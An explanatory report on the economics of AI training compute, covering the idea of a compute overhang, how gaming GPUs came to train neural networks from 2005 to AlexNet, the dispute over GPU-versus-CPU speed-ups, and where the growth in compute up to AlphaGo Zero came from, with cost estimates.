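# Compute overhang and the economics of scaling: where the first gains in AI training compute came from, and why later ones cost more

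## What are training compute and a compute overhang?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data, so a larger model or more data requires more arithmetic. Notable models of 2010 took about 10^15 operations on average. Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a published figure, took 10^25, a ten-billion-fold increase according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

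A compute overhang is, roughly, computing power that AI developers could use but do not use yet. The idea matters here because modern AI developed on hardware made for another purpose. The graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a chip for drawing three-dimensional images, and video-game sales paid for its design and mass production. Cheap hardware explains some of the growth in training compute, and larger budgets explain much of the rest. The savings from using another industry's hardware run out, while budgets can keep rising as long as somebody is willing to pay.

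### Why neural networks run on graphics chips

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights (also called parameters), adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. If many inputs are stacked into one grid and the weights into another, the multiplying and adding together are a matrix multiplication.

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction. In the backward pass, the computer works out how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A standard layer needs three matrix multiplications per step, one forward and two backward, according to *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025). In a language model with 30 billion parameters, these layers account for over 90% of the arithmetic.

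Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mkn operations, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), because each of the mkn products needs one multiplication and one addition. Each weight therefore requires two operations per token (a word or a piece of a word) in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. This gives the rule of thumb that EleutherAI, an open research group, uses for transformers, the design behind today's language models: training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

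GPUs suit this work because the entries of the output matrix do not depend on one another, so a machine can compute thousands of them at the same time. According to the programming guide from NVIDIA, the leading GPU maker, a general-purpose processor (CPU) runs a few tens of instruction sequences in parallel, each as fast as possible, and uses much of its silicon to store data nearby and control which instructions run next. A GPU runs thousands of slower sequences and uses more of its transistors for arithmetic. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in GPUs, but the point is not contentious, and *Compute Forecast*, from the forecasting project AI 2027, gives the same reason for preferring them. Drawing game scenes, which GPUs were built for, also means repeating one small calculation for a great many points. GPUs therefore suited machine learning by accident, and few researchers in the field took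 advantage of that before 2012.

Training runs don't reach a chip's advertised speed, though. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed one layer of BERT, a widely used language model, on NVIDIA's V100 chips. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The other 0.2% of operations took 39% of the time because their speed depends mainly on how fast data arrives from memory. Even Megatron, software tuned for large models, reached only 30% of the hardware's peak speed.

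### Units

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, which Our World in Data defines as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Much of the literature uses "FLOPS" or "FLOPs" for both, so readers have to tell from context whether a figure is an amount or a rate.

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done at 10^15 operations per second over one day (86,400 seconds), or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The small model above would need about 1.4 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) popularised the unit and compared it to the kilowatt-hour. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a 300,000-fold increase is about 5.5 orders of magnitude.

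Researchers usually count only the final training run, excluding failed experiments and inference, which is running the finished model for users. Developers often don't publish this figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, OpenAI multiplied two gaming graphics cards by their peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, by five and a half days, and by an assumed 33% of peak, which gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the network's operations directly gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The close agreement is partly luck, since OpenAI claims accuracy only to within a factor of two or three, but an error of that size matters little for a trend that spans five orders of magnitude.

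### Dollars, price and use

The AlexNet estimate multiplies chips, time, peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. Prices turn it into an economic statement. Chips multiplied by time is a quantity of hardware time, and a buyer pays for it in dollars, so the same product becomes:

**training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar of hardware time × fraction of peak speed achieved**

The middle term depends on price-performance, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats as the conversion rate from money invested to operations performed. The last term is called utilisation.

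An example with round numbers illustrates the identity. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the price of NVIDIA's H100 chip at about $30,000 and its speed at about 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The example assumes that the chip works for four years and that each training run is charged for the fraction of that time it uses (its amortised cost). A dollar then buys about 4 × 10^18 FLOP at peak speed, or about 1.3 × 10^18 at a third of peak. At the lower rate, a million dollars buys 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times what Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, estimates was used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The real bill would be higher, because this calculation leaves out electricity, cooling, networking and staff.

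Since the three terms multiply, their logarithms add:

**log(compute) = log(dollars) + log(FLOP per dollar) + log(utilisation)**

The growth in training compute can therefore be divided between cheaper chips and higher spending. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses estimates that training compute grew fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, while hardware gave 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that spending grew 3.57-fold a year. In natural logarithms, 1.61 = 0.34 + 1.27, so cheaper chips account for about 21% of the growth and higher spending for 79%. Other estimates change the split only slightly. The share from cheaper chips is 20% with the hardware rate of 1.37 that *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) takes from Epoch AI. It is 23% with the original hardware rate of 1.4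 and Epoch AI's slower estimate of compute growth, 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

The ten-billion-fold increase at the start of this section understates hardware's share of the growth in training compute, because it compares an average model of 2010 with the largest disclosed model of 2023. The 2010 model that used the most training compute on Epoch AI's list took 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP, and growth from there was 8.3 orders of magnitude rather than ten. Compute per dollar rose 50- to 200-fold over about fifteen years, or 1.7 to 2.3 orders of magnitude, so cheaper hardware explains between a fifth and just over a quarter of that growth.

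Gundlach and colleagues leave utilisation out, so their figure for money includes any gain in it. That gain is probably small. Epoch AI found that utilisation improved by about 1.1 times a year, which would make it 7% of the growth in compute, though only 22 models had usable data. Utilisation also can't exceed 100% of peak, so a developer who starts at 30% can gain at most a factor of 3.3, about half an order of magnitude, and only once.

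A second omission, the one-time gain from switching from CPUs to GPUs, matters more for the history of gaming chips. The hardware rate of 1.4 is based partly on the prices of GPUs that researchers were already using, and a trend line through GPUs does not include that gain. If the gain was large, the yearly rates understate how much cheap hardware contributed at the beginning.

### What counts as an overhang

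The older definition comes from forecasting. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* applies the term to a situation where, by the time someone writes the software for a powerful AI system, there is already enough hardware to run many such systems, and its owners can divert it to AI. One powerful system would then quickly become many. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems are costly and rare.

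That definition is mostly about running AI systems rather than training them. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog sums up this older sense as "inference is cheap" and says it is less common than it was. People still worry that, although training a model can take an enormous cluster, anyone who then holds the weights may be able to run a great many copies.

In later usage, an overhang is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This sense comes up in arguments about whether governments should pause large runs. During a pause, chips would keep getting cheaper and developers could keep saving money, so the first run afterward might be much larger than any before it.

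*Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short forum post, calls this the best candidate for a standard definition, but mainly advises avoiding the term or defining it at every use. It reports that researchers mean several things by the term. When the author asked some friends, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author rejects that definition because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim is meaningless unless someone specifies the methods. In the comments, one reader defended a related idea, that the field may be a few easy insights away from building general AI with far less compute than today's largest runs use. Another welcomed the complaint, then listed seven things they had used the term for.

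This report follows that advice and uses two terms for the economics of training. *Hardware overhang* means computing hardware that already exists for other uses and that its owners could divert to AI once the software is ready. This extends AI Impacts' idea to training. *Spending headroom* means the gap between what the largest training run costs and what the richest developers could pay for one. *Compute overhang* is the general term for either condition.

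A hardware overhang and headroom affect different terms of the identity. A hardware overhang raises the FLOP that a dollar buys, because another market has already covered much of the development cost. Headroom allows more dollars to be spent but doesn't change the price of compute. A student with two gaming cards and no budget benefits from a hardware overhang but has no headroom. A company that could afford ten times as many purpose-built AI chips at full price has headroom but doesn't benefit from a hardware overhang.

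### Newman's thesis

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a May 2026 essay in Second Thoughts, Steve Newman argues that the AI boom has been drawing down an "overhang of untapped potential". He writes that the chip industry was already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most went into video games, but their arithmetic suited language models just as well. Chip factories can also switch easily between designs, so manufacturers could move capacity from other chips to GPUs, and designers could adapt the GPUs to deep learning. Newman also counts the world's stock of digital text and the amount of office work already done on computers as part of the overhang. He credits the whole overhang with the very fast growth of AI computing capacity since 2022, and he thinks it may peter out over the next few years.

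The claim about gaming chips and the claim about factories need different evidence. The first depends on how large a discount early researchers got from the games market. A count of 100 million GPUs a year shows little by itself, since AlexNet needed only two. The second depends on how quickly factories can switch to making AI chips. If they can switch quickly, a surge of AI spending buys more chips at about the old price. Otherwise, the surge raises the price. *GATE* assumes that a small buyer pays a constant price for compute, but that very large investments make each further unit cost more worldwide, because the semiconductor supply chain takes time to expand.

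So the 79% share for spending does not refute Newman. The identity measures how much developers spent, but it does not explain why the industry could turn so much money into chips without a steep rise in price. Adaptable factories may be a large part of the reason. If so, rising prices for chips and memory would be an early sign that the spare capacity is running out.

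## How did video-game chips come to train neural networks, and how much did they gain?

Researchers made a one-time gain when they moved neural networks from CPUs to graphics cards. Early claims about the size of that gain range from almost nothing to more than a hundredfold. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how well each team had programmed the CPU it used for comparison.

### Arithmetic disguised as graphics

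Before 2007, programmers could use a graphics card only through drawing commands. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a neural network on one by writing the arithmetic as instructions for drawing a picture. Their patent application, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, dates back to December 2003.

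The three researchers wanted to speed up handwriting recognition, where training could take more than three weeks. They distrusted chips built specially for machine learning, which tended to be expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. One of the three had experienced several such failures. A high-end gaming card, by contrast, cost $200 to $500, and each new generation ran existing programs faster.

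Programmers disguised matrix calculations as drawing by using pixel shaders, short programs that the card runs once for every pixel of a triangle to work out the pixel's colour. A colour consists of four numbers, so a rectangular image can hold a matrix. To add two matrices, the programmers loaded both as surface textures and had the card "draw" a third image, in which each pixel's colour was the sum of the matching pixels' colours in the other two.

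Matrix multiplication was harder. Each entry of the result is a sum of many products, but a shader working on one pixel can't read what is being computed for neighbouring pixels, a restriction that lets the card work on all the pixels at once. So one pass computed partial products, and further passes added them up. Training a network with two layers of weights took about twenty different shaders.

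The gain was modest. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a GeForce 6800 Ultra trained a network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast as ordinary code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's tuned mathematics library made the same Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only 1.5 times as fast as the tuned CPU. With 200 hidden units, the tuned CPU was faster than the card. An ATI card ran up to seven times as fast as the ordinary code, but its lower numerical precision roughly doubled the network's error rate.

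NVIDIA released the first version of CUDA, a programming language similar to C, in 2007. Until then, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), the only way to program a GPU was to translate the problem into graphics operations. With CUDA, programmers no longer had to work with triangles, textures and colours. They could write a function and tell the card to run thousands of copies of it, called threads. Threads in the same group share a small, fast memory and can wait for one another, so they can add up a sum without the extra drawing passes. Buck, who had moved to NVIDIA by the time the 2005 paper appeared, later led CUDA's development.

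Programming graphics cards was still difficult with CUDA. Moving data between main memory and the card was often the slowest step, so programmers had to keep the weights on the card and send training examples in large batches. They also had to make neighbouring threads read neighbouring memory locations.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford ran one of the first large neural-network experiments with CUDA, described in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). They trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns in unlabelled data one layer at a time. The published examples they list had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted to train networks with 100 million. They compared a GeForce GTX 280 graphics card with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU running a fast linear algebra library. For a layer with 45 million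 weights, the card processed a million image patches in 29 minutes, while the CPU took almost 35 hours, making the card 73 times as fast. For the smallest layer they tried, it was 13 times as fast. Using the card cut the training time for a four-layer network with about 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day.

The 73-fold speed-up partly reflects the CPU's slowdown on the larger layer. Going from a layer with 4 million weights to the one with 45 million increases the work per example 10.75 times. The card's running time grew 9.4 times, while the CPU's grew 42 times. If the CPU had kept up its earlier pace, the card would have been about 19 times faster. For networks in which each unit connects to only a small patch of the image, Raina and colleagues measured a speed-up of about ten times.

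Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card to train plain fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Such networks had fallen behind more complicated methods on MNIST, including other kinds of neural network. The team trained them with backpropagation, the decades-old method built on the backward pass, but made them far larger than usual. Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35% against the previous best of 0.39%. They reported a 40-fold speedup over a CPU, so the same training on a CPU would have taken about six months. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), claimed a speedup of more than 50-fold.

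The record was due partly to the card and partly to changes the program made to the training images. Before each pass through the 60,000 images, the program rotated, stretched and bent them, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice and couldn't simply memorise them.

AlexNet applied a similar method to photographs. Its creators, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, trained a network with 60 million parameters to sort images into 1,000 categories, using 1.2 million labelled images from ImageNet, a large public collection. Training took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 cards with 3 GB of memory each, and in their 2012 paper they name memory and training time as the main limits on the network's size. A single network's top five guesses left out the correct label for 18.2% of images. The competition entry averaged the guesses of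 seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of images, and had an error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed image features, had an error of 26.2%.

### A thousand machines or three

Google tried the same thing with CPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 16,000 CPU cores across 1,000 machines for three days. Each copy of the network spanned 169 machines, and five copies trained at once, exchanging updates through central servers. The images were unlabelled, but one unit in the trained network could tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cats and human bodies.

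Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment at Stanford with three machines, each holding four GeForce GTX 680 cards. ("COTS" means commodity off-the-shelf.) Their network had 1.8 billion parameters, and their best face detector reached 88%. They report that the three machines can train a network with a billion parameters in a couple of days. With all 16 of their machines they trained a network with 11 billion parameters in about three days, but they did not yet have methods to make good use of the extra compute, and the larger network was slightly worse at recognising faces, cats and bodies.

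Coates and colleagues call the expense of the CPU approach "overwhelming" but give no dollar figure for either system. As a rough estimate, the twelve GTX 680 cards cost about $6,000 at their launch price of $499 each, and the three servers and fast network were extra. A thousand servers at an assumed $2,000 each would cost $2 million, but Google used its machines for only three days. If the servers' price is spread over three years of use, the run would cost about $5,500. Other researchers were kept out because they needed access to a thousand machines.

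### The dispute over speed-ups

By 2010, papers on many kinds of software claimed that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs. Engineers at Intel, which sold CPUs and so had an interest in the result, thought most of these comparisons unfair. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) compared Intel's four-core Core i7-960 with the GTX 280 on 14 common types of calculation, using well-tuned code for both. On average the card was 2.5 times as fast. It was almost 15 times as fast at detecting collisions between objects, where the program could use special graphics circuits, but slower than the CPU at sorting and at one physics calculation. They attributed the larger published figures partly to untuned CPU code and partly to comparisons between powerful graphics cards and laptop processors.

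The calculations that neural networks use matter more here than the average. In matrix multiplication, Lee and colleagues measured 364 billion operations per second on the GPU and 94 billion on the CPU, making the GPU 3.9 times as fast. In convolution, which slides a small filter across an image and which AlexNet relied on, the GPU was 2.8 times as fast. These figures leave out the time needed to move data to and from the card, so they somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage. The omission makes fairly little difference for training, since the weights stay on the card.

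A machine-learning example from 2008 supports Intel's complaint about baselines. In *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, Catanzaro et al. found that their GPU classifier ran 81 to 138 times as fast as a standard CPU library, but only 5 to 24 times as fast as CPU code they had written themselves.

The 40-fold figure for handwritten digits may have a similar explanation. Cireşan and colleagues mention two ways to speed up a CPU program. Vector instructions process four numbers at a time, so they could give at most a fourfold gain, which the team judged too small. The other way was to split the work across cores, which they considered "not easy". If their CPU program did neither, as their description suggests but doesn't confirm, perfect use of vector instructions on all four cores would have made it 16 times as fast and cut the graphics card's lead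 from 40-fold to 2.5-fold. Real code would gain less, because a processor that trains on one image at a time has to fetch millions of weights from memory for each image, and extra cores don't make the memory faster.

Andy Keane, NVIDIA's general manager of GPU computing, replied within days. He asked whether Intel's CPU tuning resembled the code people actually run, according to HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*. TechSpot reported that he also objected that Intel had tested NVIDIA's previous generation of cards instead of the new one, Fermi. The card Intel tested, the GTX 280, dated from June 2008 and the Intel chip from October 2009, according to bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs*. People outside Intel had doubts too. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, pointed to a Georgia Tech comparison, *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*.

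Keane's first point is historically fair. A graduate student choosing hardware in 2009 cared how fast the available programs ran, and few people had the time or skill to tune CPU code as well as Intel's engineers could. But this means that part of the reported gain came from differences in software, and better CPU programming could have delivered that part without a graphics card.

His second point is stronger, because AlexNet's GTX 580 was a Fermi card. Coates and colleagues timed matrix multiplication on an overclocked GTX 580 at 1,221 billion operations per second, 13 times the speed Intel measured for its own chip. Intel's result was probably about right for the cards of 2008, but it was out of date for the ones that trained AlexNet.

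Google's thousand machines had 1,333 CPU cores for every graphics card in the Stanford system. By the same measurements, a GTX 680 multiplied matrices about as fast as 46 cores of the kind Intel tested, which leaves a factor of about 29 to explain. Google's cores may have been slower, and the two programs weren't identical. Communication between machines is another likely cause. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying the parameters of even a network that fits on one card takes at least eight seconds over ordinary Ethernet, while the card needs only milliseconds of arithmetic per image, so they bought a much faster network. Their comparison with Google is therefore good evidence that a small team could do the work cheaply, but it greatly overstates how much the graphics chips contributed.

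### The size of the one-time gain

A chip that is ten times as fast saves no money if it costs ten times as much, so the comparison also needs prices. The GTX 580 launched in November 2010 at $499. The Core i7-960, which Intel was still presenting as its latest chip in June of that year, had launched at $562. The table combines these prices with the chips' peak and matrix-multiplication speeds in GFLOP/s (billions of operations per second).

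| | GTX 580 | Core i7-960 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, GFLOP/s | 1,580 | 102 | 15 |
| Peak GFLOP/s per dollar | 3.2 | 0.18 | 17 |
| Measured speed, GFLOP/s | 1,221 | 94 | 13 |
| Measured GFLOP/s per dollar | 2.4 | 0.17 | 15 |

A CPU that did twice as much per dollar would halve the ratios in the price rows, to between seven and nine. Counting the rest of the computer also lowers them. If a complete machine with the CPU costs $1,000 and adding the card brings the price to $1,500, the machine with the card delivers about ten times as many operations per dollar at peak. Most researchers already owned a desktop computer, so they paid only for the card and got closer to the full 17-fold gain.

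With well-tuned GPU and CPU code, the gain ranges from about 3-fold for the cards of 2008 to about 17-fold for the GTX 580 at list price, or 0.5 to 1.2 orders of magnitude. The 3-fold figure compares speed alone, so it holds per dollar only if the card and the CPU cost about the same. For the generation of cards that trained AlexNet, one order of magnitude is a reasonable central estimate. The claimed gains of 40- to 70-fold, or 1.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, reflect slow CPU code as well as fast chips.

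The tenfold gain from GPUs is small compared with the growth in compute for the largest training runs, which was 8.3 orders of magnitude between 2010 and 2023. Some networks already ran on GPUs by 2010, so part of the GPU gain came before this period. Epoch AI measures growth in training compute at 4.4 times a year, which amounts to a tenfold increase in about a year and a half.

The gain looked much bigger to a researcher with a fixed budget in 2010. If hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, a tenfold improvement takes almost seven years, and the full range of estimates corresponds to three to eight years. Gaming cards let small laboratories run experiments years before they could have afforded to run them on CPUs.

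### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She uses examples from early computer science to show how this can make good ideas look like failures for years. Neural networks fit this description well, because their basic training method was already decades old when graphics cards, which were designed for games, became programmable. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) treats AlexNet as the point where deep learning caught the "GPU wave".

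Early GPU researchers chose and adapted machine-learning methods to suit the chip. Steinkraus and colleagues found neural networks suitable for their card, but ruled out support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour search and other methods because they read memory too often. Eight years later, Coates and colleagues changed the network to suit the chip. Their first program reached only 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the network's units into blocks, so that every unit in a block received the same patch of the image. This turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication and more than doubled the speed.

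However, GPUs also sped up the main rival to neural networks, the support vector machine, which was the more fashionable method in the 2000s. A GPU program by Catanzaro et al. trained one 9 to 35 times as fast as the standard CPU library. So the success of neural networks can't be explained entirely by hardware that suited only them. They also had to keep improving as they grew, and experiments on CPUs showed this too. Using only CPUs, Le and colleagues reached 15.8% accuracy at sorting ImageNet pictures into 22,000 categories, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best. A company with enough ordinary computers could have discovered the value of large networks without video-game chips, but cheap graphics cards brought the discovery forward and let a university group make it.

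Hooker is more worried that as chips specialise further, ideas that don't fit them will become more expensive to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* gives the example of text diffusion, a way of generating text that may get less attention than it deserves because today's hardware suits transformers better.

AlexNet also depended on data and methods. It trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, whereas MNIST had only 60,000 small images of digits. Krizhevsky and his co-authors created more training images by cropping and mirroring the photographs. They also replaced the usual smooth activation function, which sets how strongly a unit responds to its inputs, with one that turns negative values into zero. On a smaller image task, this let a network reach the same training error in about a sixth of the passes through the data, a gain nearly as large as the one from the hardware. Finally,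 they used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of steps needed, so some of the compute that the gaming cards provided went into getting more out of a limited set of images.

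## Where did the 300,000-fold growth of 2012 to 2018 come from?

AlexNet trained on two gaming graphics cards in 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Google's DeepMind published in October 2017, used about 320,000 times as much compute. Faster chips explain part of the increase, but most of it came from using far more chips at once, which made training more expensive.

*AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, compares the growth in training compute with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They plotted 15 AI systems and fitted a line on which training compute doubled every 3.4 months, so it grew more than tenfold a year. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold over the whole period.

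### Fifteen data points

Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and for which they could estimate the amount. They counted operations where possible. For example, ResNet, an image-recognition network, needs 11.4 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process one image. Each pair is two operations, and including the backward pass triples the total. Training on 1.2 million images, each shown 128 times, therefore takes about 10^19 FLOP, or 0.117 petaflop/s-days.

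When a paper left out the details needed to count operations directly, OpenAI estimated compute from the number of chips and the training time, as in the AlexNet estimate. It usually assumed 33% utilisation for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. For Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, the two methods give 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Some estimates involve more guesswork. The published training run for Google's translation system implies about 2.5 petaflop/s-days, which OpenAI multiplied by 32 because the production version used much more data.

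The choice of systems matters more than these errors. An appendix lists important results that used little compute, including the transformer, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017. That is 15 times as much as AlexNet used but only about 1/20,000 as much as AlphaGo Zero. The 3.4-month trend therefore describes the projects that used the most compute, and a researcher could still make a major discovery with a few GPUs.

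### How training spread across many chips

OpenAI divides the history into four periods. Speeds in the table are per chip, in TFLOP/s (10^12 operations per second).

| Period | Typical hardware | Petaflop/s-days per run |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | GPUs uncommon | not given |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1–8 GPUs at 1–2 TFLOP/s | 0.001–0.1 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10–100 GPUs at 5–10 TFLOP/s | 0.1–10 |
| 2016 to 2017 | larger clusters, some with specialised chips | up to about 1,860 |

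From the second period to the third, the number of chips rose about tenfold and their speed fivefold. Compute rose a hundredfold, so longer runs account for the remaining factor of about two. Amodei and Hernandez say custom hardware drove part of the trend, but they give most of the credit to researchers, who kept working out how to train on more chips at once and accepted the higher bills.

The usual way to train on several GPUs is to split the data between them. Each GPU holds a full copy of the network and processes its own share of each batch of examples. The GPUs then average the weight changes they have calculated, so every copy makes the same update. They have to do this at every step, so they sit idle when the links between them are slow.

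Using more chips this way also means using larger batches, which have diminishing returns. The average over a batch is a noisy estimate of how the weights should change, and the noise shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. Using four times as many chips to process four times as many examples halves the noise, but the network still gets only one update. According to OpenAI, diminishing returns limited the value of larger runs between 2014 and 2016.

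Researchers then found ways to train with much larger batches, and faster links shortened the wait at each step. Google introduced the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip it designed for neural networks. Some projects also needed much less communication. Neural Architecture Search trained thousands of separate networks, so Google could spread them over 800 GPUs without averaging weight changes across all 800.

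AlphaGo Zero took this further by learning from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move, using the network to judge the positions it reached. It then adjusted the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves selected by the search. The games were independent, so thousands of chips could play at once and send their results to a smaller group that updated the weights. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, that group initially had 64 GPUs, with 19 CPU servers to hold the shared weights. Each batch contained 2,048 board positions, or 32 per GPU.

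Playing the games used nearly all the compute. The longest run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, using a network of about 80 layers. Each layer computes 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, and each number is a sum of 2,304 products, so evaluating one position takes about 34 billion operations. At 211 moves per game on average, the games would have taken roughly 3,900 petaflop/s-days, about twice OpenAI's figure for the whole run. Updating the weights on 3.1 million batches would have taken about 7.5 petaflop/s-days.

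AlphaGo Zero used more than 99% of its compute to produce its own training data. AlexNet trained on photographs that people had already taken and labelled. Compute for weight updates alone grew about 1,300-fold between the two systems, while total compute grew 320,000-fold.

### Chips, speed and time

DeepMind's paper doesn't give the number of chips that played the games. The four-TPU machine it mentions is the one AlphaGo Zero used in matches after training. A blog analysis, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), calculates the number for a shorter, three-day run. Five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move, take about 6,000 days of computing, so about 2,000 TPUs must have worked in parallel to finish in three days. According to the post, Aja Huang, one of the program's developers, confirmed the number.

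*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) estimates 6,380 TPUs for the same run, mainly because it assumes that four chips worked on each move. Its assumptions imply about 5,700 for the 40-day run. The estimate of 2,000 is probably better because a developer confirmed it, but 5,700 is not absurd. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games for the next program, AlphaZero, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

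The table splits the growth since AlexNet, in orders of magnitude. It includes Neural Architecture Search and Xception, an image-recognition network that trained on 60 GPUs for 30 days, because neither depended on self-play. "Speed" is the speed achieved in training. Figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| From AlexNet to | Number of chips | Speed per chip | Length of run | Total |
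|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with 2,000 TPUs | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with 5,700 TPUs | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

In every row, the number of chips accounts for at least half of the growth. AlphaGo Zero used 2,000 TPUs, a thousand times as many chips as AlexNet. Each chip was about 45 times as fast and ran for seven times as long. Some of the speed may have come from less precise arithmetic. Google's first TPUs worked with 8-bit whole numbers, and OpenAI counts an addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of its precision.

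Clusters have grown much more slowly since 2016. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares the 800 GPUs used for Neural Architecture Search with the 16,384 that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. That is a 20-fold increase in eight years, compared with a 400-fold increase in the four years after AlexNet. Epoch AI later attributed about 40% of compute growth to the number of chips for models in the top ten by compute, and 48% for those in the top five.

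### The same growth in dollars

AlexNet's two graphics cards cost $998 at their launch price. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumes that developers replace hardware after two years. On that basis, the amortised cost of AlexNet's five and a half days of training was about $7.50, excluding electricity and the rest of the computer.

AlphaGo Zero's cost is much less certain. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates $35.4 million for the 40-day run, based on the number of TPUs used and Google's public rental price of $6.50 an hour. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, thinks Google's internal cost was probably a tenth of the rental price. He puts the final run at about $3 million and the whole project, including earlier experiments, at $3 million to $10 million.

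The price of the hardware gives another estimate of the run's cost. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, put the hardware at $25 million. In *Zero performance*, a discussion among Go programmers, Pascutto (2017) pointed out that this figure made sense only if training had used thousands of TPUs. Carey quotes a report that the hardware cost up to $35 million and that other DeepMind projects also used it. If $25 million of hardware lasts two years, using it for 40 days costs $1.4 million. OpenAI suggested a lower figure, writing that the hardware for the largest runs cost "single digit millions of dollars". If that means $5 million, the run cost about $270,000.

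One can also start from AlexNet's cost instead of estimating the bill, and apply the general fall in the price of compute, which Carey puts at tenfold every 4 to 12 years.

| How the cost is estimated | Cost of AlphaGo Zero's run | Growth from more spending | Growth from cheaper compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices fall tenfold in 4 years | $130,000 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| $5 million of hardware over two years | $270,000 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
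| Prices fall tenfold in 12 years | $900,000 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| $25 million of hardware over two years | $1.4 million | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| A tenth of the rental price (Carey) | $3 million | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Full rental price | $35 million | 6.7 | −1.2 |

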